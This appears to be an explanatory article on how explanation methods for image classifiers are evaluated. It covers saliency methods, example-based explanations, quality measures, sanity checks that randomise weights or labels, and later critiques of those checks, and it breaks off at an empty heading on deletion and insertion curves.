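# Evaluating explanations of image classifiers and how far the results generalise

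## How image classifiers are explained, and what is tested

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for each of a fixed list of categories, such as goldfinch, fire engine or teapot. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the scores fit a large collection of labelled photographs. The best-known collection is ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 categories. Reading the weights does not reveal why a photograph received its label, and researchers have proposed many methods for explaining predictions since the early 2010s.

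Methods for explaining image classifiers fall into two families. An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, scores each pixel or region by how much it mattered to the prediction. Software usually draws it as a coloured overlay on the image. An example-based explanation shows other images, usually from the training set, and leaves the one being classified unmarked.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation, and that different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Explanations therefore need to be tested. The test results also need checking, because they may not hold for another method, measure, network, set of images or group of users.

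### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Write $x$ for this list and $f_c(x)$ for the score that the network computes for class $c$. The prediction is the class with the highest score. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

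Many explanation methods work on a class's score before it is converted to a probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred this score because lowering the other classes' scores is enough to raise a class's probability.

Convolutional networks, the standard design of the 2010s, slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording where a pattern occurs. The pattern may be an edge or a patch of colour in the first layers, and something like an eye or a wing in later ones. The grids become coarser from layer to layer, down to 14 × 14 or 7 × 7 cells, and the last layers combine them into class scores. The convolutional networks used most often in older tests of explanations are VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

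A vision transformer, a design from 2020, cuts the image into square patches, 196 of them in the common model ViT-B/16, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. An extra class token joins them. In every layer each token takes in a weighted mixture of all the tokens, and the weights form the attention matrix

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $Q$ and $K$ hold two sets of vectors computed from the tokens and $d$ is the length of those vectors. After the last layer the network computes the class scores from the class token alone. Many later transformers depart from this plan. Swin confines attention to windows of neighbouring patches, EfficientViT replaces the softmax with a cheaper linear formula, and neither has a class token. Some explanation methods depend on exactly the parts that these designs leave out.

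### Attribution maps

The example for all the methods is an imaginary photograph of a male American goldfinch, bright yellow with black wings and a black cap, perched on a thistle head in front of a blurred meadow. The network gives its highest score to "goldfinch". An attribution map assigns a number $a_i$ to each pixel $i$ of this picture. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that this task has no unique solution, because one score has to be divided among thousands of pixels. Each method therefore uses its own definition of what it means for a pixel to matter, and these definitions differ more than the similar-looking heatmaps suggest.

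The oldest definition still in wide use is the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear classifier, $f_c(x) = w^{\top}x + b$, in which the size of the weight $w_i$ plainly shows how much pixel $i$ counts. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score. The map takes the largest of the three colour channels $k$:

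$$a_i = \max_k \left|\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_{i,k}}\right|$$

A single backward pass through the network produces the whole map. On the goldfinch photograph, the map would mark the pixels where a tiny change of colour would affect the score most.

Those need not be the pixels that produced the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the difference with a network that has one input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, but it has already levelled off at $x = 1$. The gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, and the only input there is gets no credit. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, to the real one:

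$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average gradient is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output. The attributions always sum to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral.

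The choice of baseline affects the goldfinch's map. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is close to zero wherever the photograph is black, so the map leaves the cap and wings almost blank even if the score depends heavily on them. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the formula follows uniquely from a few reasonable axioms. But Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original claims, and they prove uniqueness from other sets of axioms. These proofs do not settle whether the map is any good, and Wang and colleagues caution that axioms of this sort may not be enough to produce a meaningful explanation.

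Raw gradient maps usually look like scattered dots. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that no human could tell apart, and proposed to average them over $n$ copies of the photograph with random noise $\varepsilon_j$ added:

$$a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f_c(x+\varepsilon_j)}{\partial x}$$

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that on Inception v3, a convolutional network of the time, noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well, and averaging over more than 50 noisy copies of an image changed the map little, both judged by eye. The paper also leaves open the possibility that the scattered dots in unsmoothed maps accurately show how the network works, in which case smoothing would make a map more attractive but less accurate.

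Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the calculation from the pixels to the last convolutional layer. Let $G^k$ be the $k$-th feature map there, with $Z$ cells:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial G^k_{uv}}, \qquad a = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k G^k\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ measures how strongly the class score responds, on average, to feature map $k$. The second formula adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero. The result is a coarse grid, 14 × 14 for VGG-16, which software enlarges to cover the image. In a picture with a cat and a dog, the maps for the two classes differ clearly, unlike those from several finer-grained methods of the period. But the maps lack detail. Selvaraju and colleagues note that a Grad-CAM map can locate a cat without showing why the label was "tiger cat". For the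 goldfinch, the map would highlight the body without distinguishing the cap from the wing.

Occlusion, RISE and LIME need no access to the inside of the network. They alter the photograph and record what happens to the score. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered one portion of the image at a time, and the usual occlusion map records the drop for each covered region $R$:

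$$a_R = f_c(x) - f_c(x \text{ with } R \text{ covered})$$

RISE covers many places at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the image by $N$ random masks $M_j$, which leave some regions visible and darken the rest, and average the masks with the resulting scores as weights:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_c(x\odot M_j)\,M_j(i)$$

Here $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask value. The method makes each mask by enlarging a small random grid with soft edges and shifting it at random. Masking each pixel separately would take far more samples, and slight pixel changes can cause large, unexpected changes in a network's score. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) interprets $a_i$, ignoring the soft edges, as the average score over the masked images in which pixel $i$ stays visible.

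For LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the picture into super-pixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels, grey out random subsets of them, and fit a simple linear model $g$ to the scores:

$$\min_g \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f_c(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

Each $z$ is an altered image, and $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros showing which super-pixels it keeps. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ makes altered images closer to the original count more. The map consists of the weights given to the super-pixels, and a cap on how many can be non-zero keeps it readable.

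Any of these methods could show that covering the thistle lowers the "goldfinch" score, which a viewer might not have guessed. But they are slow. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ran 13 attribution methods on eight networks and measured about 0.03 seconds for a Grad-CAM map, 0.7 for RISE, 1.5 for LIME and 11 for occlusion. Covering part of a photograph with a grey square also makes it unlike anything in the training set, which may be enough to lower the score.

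Vision transformers invited methods of their own. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. Because every layer also passes each token along unchanged, the identity matrix $I$ gets an equal share:

$$R_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(A_\ell + I)\,R_{\ell-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

The class token's row of the final $R$ is the map over patches. The calculation uses no class score, so rollout would give the goldfinch photograph the same map for "goldfinch" as for "teapot". *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) also points out this limitation.

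AttnLRP does begin with a class score. It belongs to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a group of methods that treat the score as a fixed quantity of "relevance" and pass it backwards, each layer dividing what it receives among its own inputs. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, supplied rules for the operations peculiar to transformers. Where the network multiplies two computed matrices, each factor receives half the relevance. At the softmax, which turns one row of raw values $z_j$ into attention weights $A_j$, a linear approximation gives

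$$R_{z_j} = z_j\Big(R_{A_j} - A_j\sum_k R_{A_k}\Big)$$

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on vision transformers and language models and found it more faithful than competing methods. *Revisiting LRP* argues that the existing LRP rules for transformers overlook positional encoding, the part of the input that records each patch's position, so the relevance no longer adds up as it should.

Every attribution map marks locations in an image, whatever formula produces it. If the goldfinch's wing is highlighted, a viewer cannot tell whether its colour, outline or feather pattern mattered. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, give the example of a map that does not show whether a network has learned "bird beak" or just "bright area". A classifier can also depend on a property of the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which no selection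 of super-pixels could explain. A map can still be informative. Petsiuk and colleagues applied RISE to a photograph of two birds for which ResNet-50 gave "person" a probability of 39 per cent, and the map placed most of the evidence for a person on the left-hand bird.

### Example-based explanations

Near its last layer, a network represents each image $x$ as a shorter list of numbers, its internal representation $h(x)$. A nearest-neighbour explanation shows the training images $x_j$ with the smallest distance $\lVert h(x) - h(x_j)\rVert$. For the goldfinch, these might be five more yellow birds, four of them on thistles. A "warbler" label on one of the five would be a useful warning. The viewer would still not know whether the yellow, the cap or the thistle made the representations similar, or whether those five images affected the prediction.

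Influence concerns that effect. It is the change in a prediction that would follow from removing a training image $z$ and training again:

$$\mathrm{Inf}(z) = f_c(x;\theta) - f_c(x;\theta_{-z})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights learned from the full training set and $\theta_{-z}$ for those learned without $z$. Nobody can retrain a large network once for each of a million images, so researchers estimate influence by various measures, which then need testing themselves. A highly influential image may look little like the goldfinch. It could be a yellow warbler that helped to fix the boundary between the two species. Influence thus connects the prediction to its history in the training data, while leaving the viewer to work out what in either picture made the connection.

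Part-prototype networks build the comparison into the classifier. ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns several prototypes $p_j$ for each class, and its training procedure ties each one to a patch of an actual training image. For a new photograph the network compares every cell $u$ of its last feature grid with each prototype and keeps the best match:

$$s_j = \max_u \log\frac{\lVert h_u(x)-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert h_u(x)-p_j\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

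with $\epsilon$ a small constant. The class scores are weighted sums of the $s_j$. A viewer would see the goldfinch's wing beside a wing from the training set, with a number for the match, and that number really does enter the score. Neither nearest neighbours nor influential images have this advantage, since a separate program finds them after the prediction. Two patches that are close in the network's representation may nevertheless look unlike to a person, and because each cell draws on a wide area of the image, the displayed patch only roughly indicates which pixels produced the match.

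### Four qualities of an explanation

Tests of explanations measure different properties under similar names, and four of these properties need to be distinguished. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the network's output depends on. A localisation score measures how much an attribution map overlaps the object that people have marked. Stability is how little an explanation changes when the image changes slightly but the prediction stays the same. Usefulness is how much seeing the explanation measurably improves people's performance on a stated task.

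If a network recognises goldfinches largely by the thistles in the pictures, a faithful map marks the thistles and gets a poor localisation score. Petsiuk and colleagues made this point with a car on a road. Scoring the map against a box drawn around the car penalises it for correctly showing that the road mattered. An unfaithful map can also score well. One control explanation, meaning an uninformative one used for comparison, is a round blob in the middle of every picture. The blob is perfectly stable, but it has no faithfulness because it is drawn without consulting any network. It still localises rather well, because photographers tend to put things in the middle. In the 1,000 ImageNet pictures that Nishankar and colleagues used, the box around the object filled 59 per cent of the frame on average.

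Attention rollout comes close to this. Nishankar and colleagues found it the most stable of the 13 methods on ViT-B/16. Its sensitivity to small image changes was 0.09, compared with 0.19 for RISE, the next most stable, and 1.94 for Grad-CAM. Its maps are nearly flat, so little in them can change. In the pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of a map lies inside the object's box, it scored 0.64, only slightly above the 0.61 for random points. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) measured faithfulness by removing patches in order of importance and then in the reverse order. Rollout came last of four methods on ImageNet, with 0.27 against 0.38 for the best.

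Deliberately improving one quality of an explanation does not guarantee that the others will improve. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) describes a way of training vision transformers so that their explanation maps stay consistent when the image is flipped. Stability on ViT-B/16 rose from 0.14 to 0.27. Localisation improved most for the kind of map used in training, and results for a second, gradient-based kind were mixed.

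An explanation can have the other qualities without being useful. A faithful map made of a thousand scattered pixels, for example, may help nobody. Dembinsky and colleagues stress that when a map looks wrong, a viewer cannot tell whether the network or the explanation method is at fault; a map that looks right may also come from an error in the explanation method that happens to hide a bad prediction process.

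The review by Dembinsky and colleagues shows that research has covered some qualities of explanations more than others. They went through 1,459 articles, found 362 that proposed a measure of explanation quality or a variant of one, and sorted the measures into 41 groups under seven headings. Eighteen groups are aimed directly at fidelity (their word for faithfulness), 12 at plausibility (the fit with human expectations) and two at consistency across repeated runs. The review also covers stability, which it calls continuity. It leaves out usefulness because it includes only measures that a computer can calculate without human subjects. The most popular approach, with 119 references, compares explanations with a known or annotated right answer. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that when people supply the annotations, this comparison tends to measure plausibility instead of fidelity.

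Attribution maps have had most of the attention. For example-based explanations, the review found 15 groups of measures with support in the literature and ten more that it judged could be adapted in principle. Few measures for either type of explanation come with a threshold for what counts as good. The review did not test the measures against one another, so it does not show how often they agree. Developers of new methods choose which measures to use. For example, *DAVE* (2026) presents an attribution method for vision transformers and evaluates it on localisation and faithfulness.

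### Four ways a result may fail to generalise

Most tests end in a ranking of methods, and to ask whether a result generalises is often to ask whether two rankings agree. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. With $n$ methods, and $d_i$ for the difference between the two ranks of method $i$,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If five methods rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in one test and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in another, the differences are −1, 1, 0, −1 and 1, their squares add up to 4, and Spearman's rank correlation is $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed ones give −1, and unrelated ones give values around 0. Even at 0.8, the two tests rank different methods first, and with only five methods, one random ordering in fifteen would give a correlation at least this high.

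A result may not carry over to another measure, even one meant to capture the same quality. For example, deleting the region a map marks and inserting that region into a blank image are both treated as tests of faithfulness. If the goldfinch's cap and wing are each sufficient for the label, a map that marks only the wing does badly on the deletion test, because the cap keeps the classifier's score up, but very well on the insertion test.

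An explanation method that works on one network may fail on another. Sometimes the method cannot run at all. Of the seven transformers in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, only ViT-B/16 has the class-token attention that rollout needs, and it is also the only one for which AttnLRP had suitable published rules. In other cases the method runs, but its explanations are worse. *HiLRP* (2026) compares 14 methods on 10 architectures and reports that no earlier attribution method is reliable on every family of vision transformer. Good results on ResNet-50, the source of much of the older evidence, are therefore weak grounds for trusting a method on a newer architecture.

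Changing the dataset can change the scores without changing how the methods rank. In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, the four methods have the same faithfulness ranking on ImageNet and on a two-class selection from the photograph collection VOC (a rank correlation of 1), but the gap between rollout and the LRP method just above it grows from 0.07 to 0.25. Someone could therefore use either dataset to choose a method, but not to judge how much the choice matters.

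Finally, a result may not hold for other people or other tasks. Selvaraju and colleagues reported that untrained users, given maps based on Grad-CAM, could tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both made the same predictions. This does not show that the same users could tell from one map that the bird is not a goldfinch, or that the map would help an ornithologist. Dembinsky and colleagues also cite studies in which people's ratings of the same explanation varied with the task and their cultural background.

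## Testing whether an explanation depends on the trained network

An attribution map can be faithful only if it depends on the network, which a blob drawn in the middle of every picture does not. A method can also run a long calculation inside a network and still produce almost the same map whatever the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed detecting such methods by destroying what the network has learned and drawing the map again. If the map for a picture of a goldfinch stays the same, it did not show anything the network had learned about goldfinches.

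### Randomising the weights and shuffling the labels

The weight test measures how much the map for an image changes when the tester replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers like those a network has before training. Adebayo and colleagues randomised all the weights at once, only one layer, or the layers in a cascade. The cascade started at the top layer, which produces the class scores, and ended at the layer that reads the pixels, with a new map computed after each step. The same test works for nearest-neighbour explanations if the tester compares the retrieved images instead of maps.

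The label test instead breaks the link between images and their categories. The tester shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a photograph of a goldfinch may be labelled a teapot, and trains a new network of the same design on them. Large networks can memorise the shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs to over 95 per cent accuracy on them, although the networks did no better than guessing on new images. The tester then compares the new network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a network trained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the true diagnoses, those maps could not show how scans relate to diagnoses.

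Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations between the maps' pixels, one keeping the signs of the scores and one using absolute values. The others were the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares maps patch by patch, and a correlation between histograms of gradients (HOG), which summarise the edges in each map. To see what a low value meant, they compared gradient maps for 50 ImageNet pictures with random noise. All four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

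They ran the weight test on Inception v3 with ImageNet, and both tests on two small networks, one convolutional and one without filters, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed practically the same however much of the network was random. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, a unit that lets positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map to sharpen it. For example, when an Inception v4 network had learned to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, its Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a copy with completely random weights.

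Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, though Grad-CAM's result depends on the measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed as high as that of the two failing methods. SmoothGrad maps also changed substantially, but the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that they came to resemble a noisy edge drawing rather than pure noise.

Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, gave mixed results. After several steps of the cascade, the outline of the bird in the test picture was still visible and the rank correlation of absolute values remained high, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, objected in 2018 that the method passes if the signs are kept. This is a fair defence of the numerical scores, but it does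 not help a viewer whose software shows strong positive and negative scores in the same colour.

### Why a map of edges convinces people

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes of brightness, without using a network or any training. On the goldfinch photograph, it would trace the bird's outline, the border of the black cap and the spiky thistle head, and leave the blurred meadow blank. A viewer who already knows that the bird is a goldfinch could easily mistake this for evidence that the network had used the right parts of the image. Adebayo and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias. They found that Guided Backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to an edge detector's.

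Some methods reproduce the picture in their maps because they multiply by the input. For a linear classifier with weights $w_i$, gradient × input gives $a_i = x_i w_i$, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the same result. With random weights, the map is therefore a noisy copy of the photograph. On MNIST, where the background is exactly zero, the map is blank outside the digit whatever the weights are. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found that multiplying by the input carries the picture's structure into the map and makes maps similar regardless of the weights.

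Convolution produces edges without any such multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 × 3 filter $w$ followed by a ReLU, whose score is the sum of all the outputs. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} s_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

In a uniform part of the picture, the nine values of $s$ around each pixel form the same pattern, so the gradient is constant there. Near an edge the pattern changes and so does the gradient, so edges show up in the gradient even if $w$ is random. Adebayo and colleagues tentatively suggest that deeper networks behave similarly.

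This analysis also makes the test's results harder to interpret. An untrained convolutional network already responds to the shapes in a picture, so a map that explains it faithfully need not look like noise. If the maps before and after randomisation are similar, the reason may be the network rather than a fault in the explanation method.

### When the images decide the outcome

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) developed this objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may respond mainly to the digit, as a trained network should. Their saliency maps then agree, and both are correct. ImageNet images, with one large object near the centre, may have the same effect.

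In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network has learned and which images the tester uses. Yona and Greenfeld's corrected comparison takes several tasks $t$ into account. If $S(x;M_t)$ is the map for the network trained on task $t$, and $S(x;M')$ the map for a random one, the effect of training on the map is

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,P(t\mid x)$$

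where $P(t\mid x)$ is the probability of task $t$ given the image. The 2018 test amounts to using only the ordinary task.

They then built tasks for which a trained and an untrained network should give different maps. For one task, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell damaged digits from whole ones. On whole digits, its Guided Backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network. For another, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some of the digits, and trained one network to name the digit and a second to identify the addition, each to 99 per cent accuracy. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation marked the object that each network had to recognise. The last task used pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only one picture determined the label. A ResNet-18 trained on these pairs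 reached 77 per cent accuracy, and its maps from both methods marked only the relevant picture. Maps for a random network, and for a network not trained on the pairs, marked both pictures.

The evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores, and it covers just two methods. It still includes a clear counterexample, which is enough to refute the general claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the network. The test also becomes much less able to tell methods apart, because the method that failed in 2018 now passes too. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, concludes that a failure is evidence about a particular combination of method, network and task. Kokhlikyan and colleagues add that the conclusions drawn from images do not carry over directly to text classifiers.

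Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, makes the objection more general. Networks can extract useful information even from corrupted labels, so randomisation may not change a network enough to change a good explanation, and the tester may blame the explanation for what the network did. A network with randomised weights does not keep classifying well, but its response to the picture's shapes can survive. In later experiments with VGG-16 and ResNet-18, accuracy on ImageNet fell to about 0.001, the level of guessing, as soon as one layer at either end was randomised.

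### Noise, layer order and skip connections

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticised the weight test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* because its results conflicted with those of another kind of test. In the other test, they replaced the regions that a map scored highest with blurred patches and measured how far the network's output fell, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures and three convolutional networks, including ResNet-50. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. The weight test had ranked Guided Backpropagation below all three.

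Part of the explanation lies in the measures of similarity. For two patches $A$ and $B$ with means $m$, variances $v$ and covariance $\mathrm{cov}(A,B)$,

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{c_1+2\,m_A m_B}{c_1+m_A^2+m_B^2}\times\frac{c_2+2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{c_2+v_A+v_B}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the second fraction almost vanishes. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh random numbers each time would thus get a nearly perfect result. Binder and colleagues prove that rank correlation and mean squared error have the same weakness. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave statistically much like noise, so a low similarity may reflect noise in the method as well as sensitivity to the weights, and the score does not separate the two.

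Randomising layers from the top down causes a different problem, because the lower layers stay intact for most of the test. Suppose the network is $f(x)=g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the intact lower layers and $g$ is the random upper ones. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the network respond to it. A faithful map should therefore give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomisation. On VGG-16, Binder and colleagues kept the layers up to the twelfth and randomised the rest. In the LRP maps, a lake surface and an area of grass remained irrelevant, while the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick stayed visible.

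Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain strong. Suppose that a unit receives a group $L$ of large inputs and a group $S$ of small ones, each large input being at least $K$ times any small one, and that its weights are random with mean zero. When the large inputs add up to a positive total, the probability that the small ones match or exceed it is at most

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{|L|}}\right)$$

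With groups of equal size and $K = 10$, this is about 3 per cent. The theorem concerns a single unit, but the maps of whole networks are consistent with it.

Skip connections, which ResNets depend on, preserve even more because they carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were strongly correlated. The LRP map therefore hardly changed, and a large change would have been wrong given that correlation.

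These arguments about intact layers apply to partial randomisation, so they do not explain the X-ray example, in which every weight was random. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a method's maps at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass.

### Attempts to repair the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to make the scores more informative by randomising from the bottom layer up, which disrupts everything above that layer at once. All the methods, including Guided Backpropagation, then looked more sensitive to the weights, and the gaps between them narrowed. The methods' ranking hardly changed, possibly because SSIM still gave better scores to noisy explanations.

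To reduce the effect of noise, their Smooth version of the test averages each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing. Gradient methods did worse on this version, and Guided Backpropagation was barely affected. On VGG-16, the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34, so noise accounts for only some of the difference.

The Efficient version does without pairwise similarity. It sorts a map's scores into 100 bins and computes the entropy, with $p_b$ the share of scores in bin $b$:

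$$\xi = -\sum_{b=1}^{100} p_b\log p_b, \qquad q=\frac{\xi_{\text{random}}-\xi_{\text{trained}}}{\xi_{\text{trained}}}$$

The reasoning is that a fully random network should yield a more disordered map than a trained one. The control explanation, a map of random numbers, is equally disordered for both networks, so its $q$ is about zero. It usually scored lower than in the original test, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below it. Guided Backpropagation now ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 result.

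Hedström and colleagues also checked whether each test's scores stay steady under slight disturbances and change under severe ones. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the Efficient version between 0.55 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect. One of the two new versions came first in all 16 combinations of dataset, network and group of methods, often by less than the variation between runs. No attribution method came out best on every network and dataset. All ten methods changed at least somewhat when the weights did, so all ten would pass a test that required only some change. Guided Grad-CAM was not among the ten, and neither Yona and Greenfeld nor Binder and colleagues retested it.

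### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for the false positives expected by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats a plausible explanation of a random network as the same kind of false discovery, and proposes using the random network as a formal null hypothesis.

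The researcher chooses a statistic $T$ that measures how well the explanation fits, computes it for the trained network, and repeats the whole analysis on $B$ randomised networks. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}$$

where the numerator counts the random networks that do at least as well as the trained one. With 20 random networks the smallest possible value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. With a single random network it is 0.5, so one striking pair of pictures proves little in this sense.

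The paper's own experiments are on language models. One used simple classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the internal layers of BERT, a language model. The classifiers did much better than chance at every layer. A comparison with chance alone would have missed that, at every layer, the result was statistically indistinguishable from those for 100 randomised copies of BERT.

For attribution maps, the paper suggests using as $T$ the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of intervening on the network. This deals with the noise problem, because random maps would not correlate with those effects, but it creates another. For a linear classifier, gradient × input gives exactly the effect of setting each pixel to zero, whether the weights are trained or random. $T$ and the p-value are then both 1 for every network, so a perfectly faithful method fails the test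 as if its explanations were spurious.

The test makes more sense for a finding about a particular network. Suppose maps for many goldfinch photographs put 40 per cent of their total score on thistles, and someone concludes that the network has learned to rely on thistles. If random networks of the same design often give the same percentage, perhaps because thistles are full of edges, the maps do not support that conclusion.

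*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls beating a random network a low bar. It identifies a deeper problem, which is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well. For instance, other researchers have altered images so that the output stayed the same while the attribution map changed arbitrarily. Comparison with random networks cannot show which of two such maps to believe.

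### What a pass and a failure license

Passing the test shows that the map changes when the network does, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes as a condition that even the most naive method should meet. It gives no reason to believe that the marked pixels mattered, because a map of random numbers would pass too. Developers can also design methods to pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient × input and LRP to use the scores for all labels instead of just the chosen one, and both then pass. The change may have improved the maps, but passing the test doesn't show that it did.

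Failing this test supports a firm conclusion, but a narrower one than many readers drew in 2018. If a method produces indistinguishable maps for a trained and a random network on a hospital's X-rays, those maps cannot show what the network learned from X-rays. This holds even if the maps match because of the network's built-in response to shapes. The failure does not show that the method would also fail on pictures with several objects, where Guided Backpropagation did well.

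Anyone relying on a map therefore has reason to run the test on their own network and images, using several random networks. This applies especially to vision transformers, since all the image experiments described here used convolutional or simpler networks. Transformers also have skip connections around every layer, so randomising a single layer may change their output very little, in which case a faithful map would also change very little.

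## Testing attribution maps by removing parts of the image

A map that changes with the network's weights can still mark the wrong pixels. Testers check the marked pixels by removing them from the photograph and running the network again. If a map of the goldfinch picture gives its highest scores to the bird's yellow breast, hiding the breast should lower the "goldfinch" probability more than hiding a piece of meadow. A digital image cannot have empty pixels, so testers have to replace the ones they remove, and the choice of replacement affects the result.

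### Deletion and insertion curves

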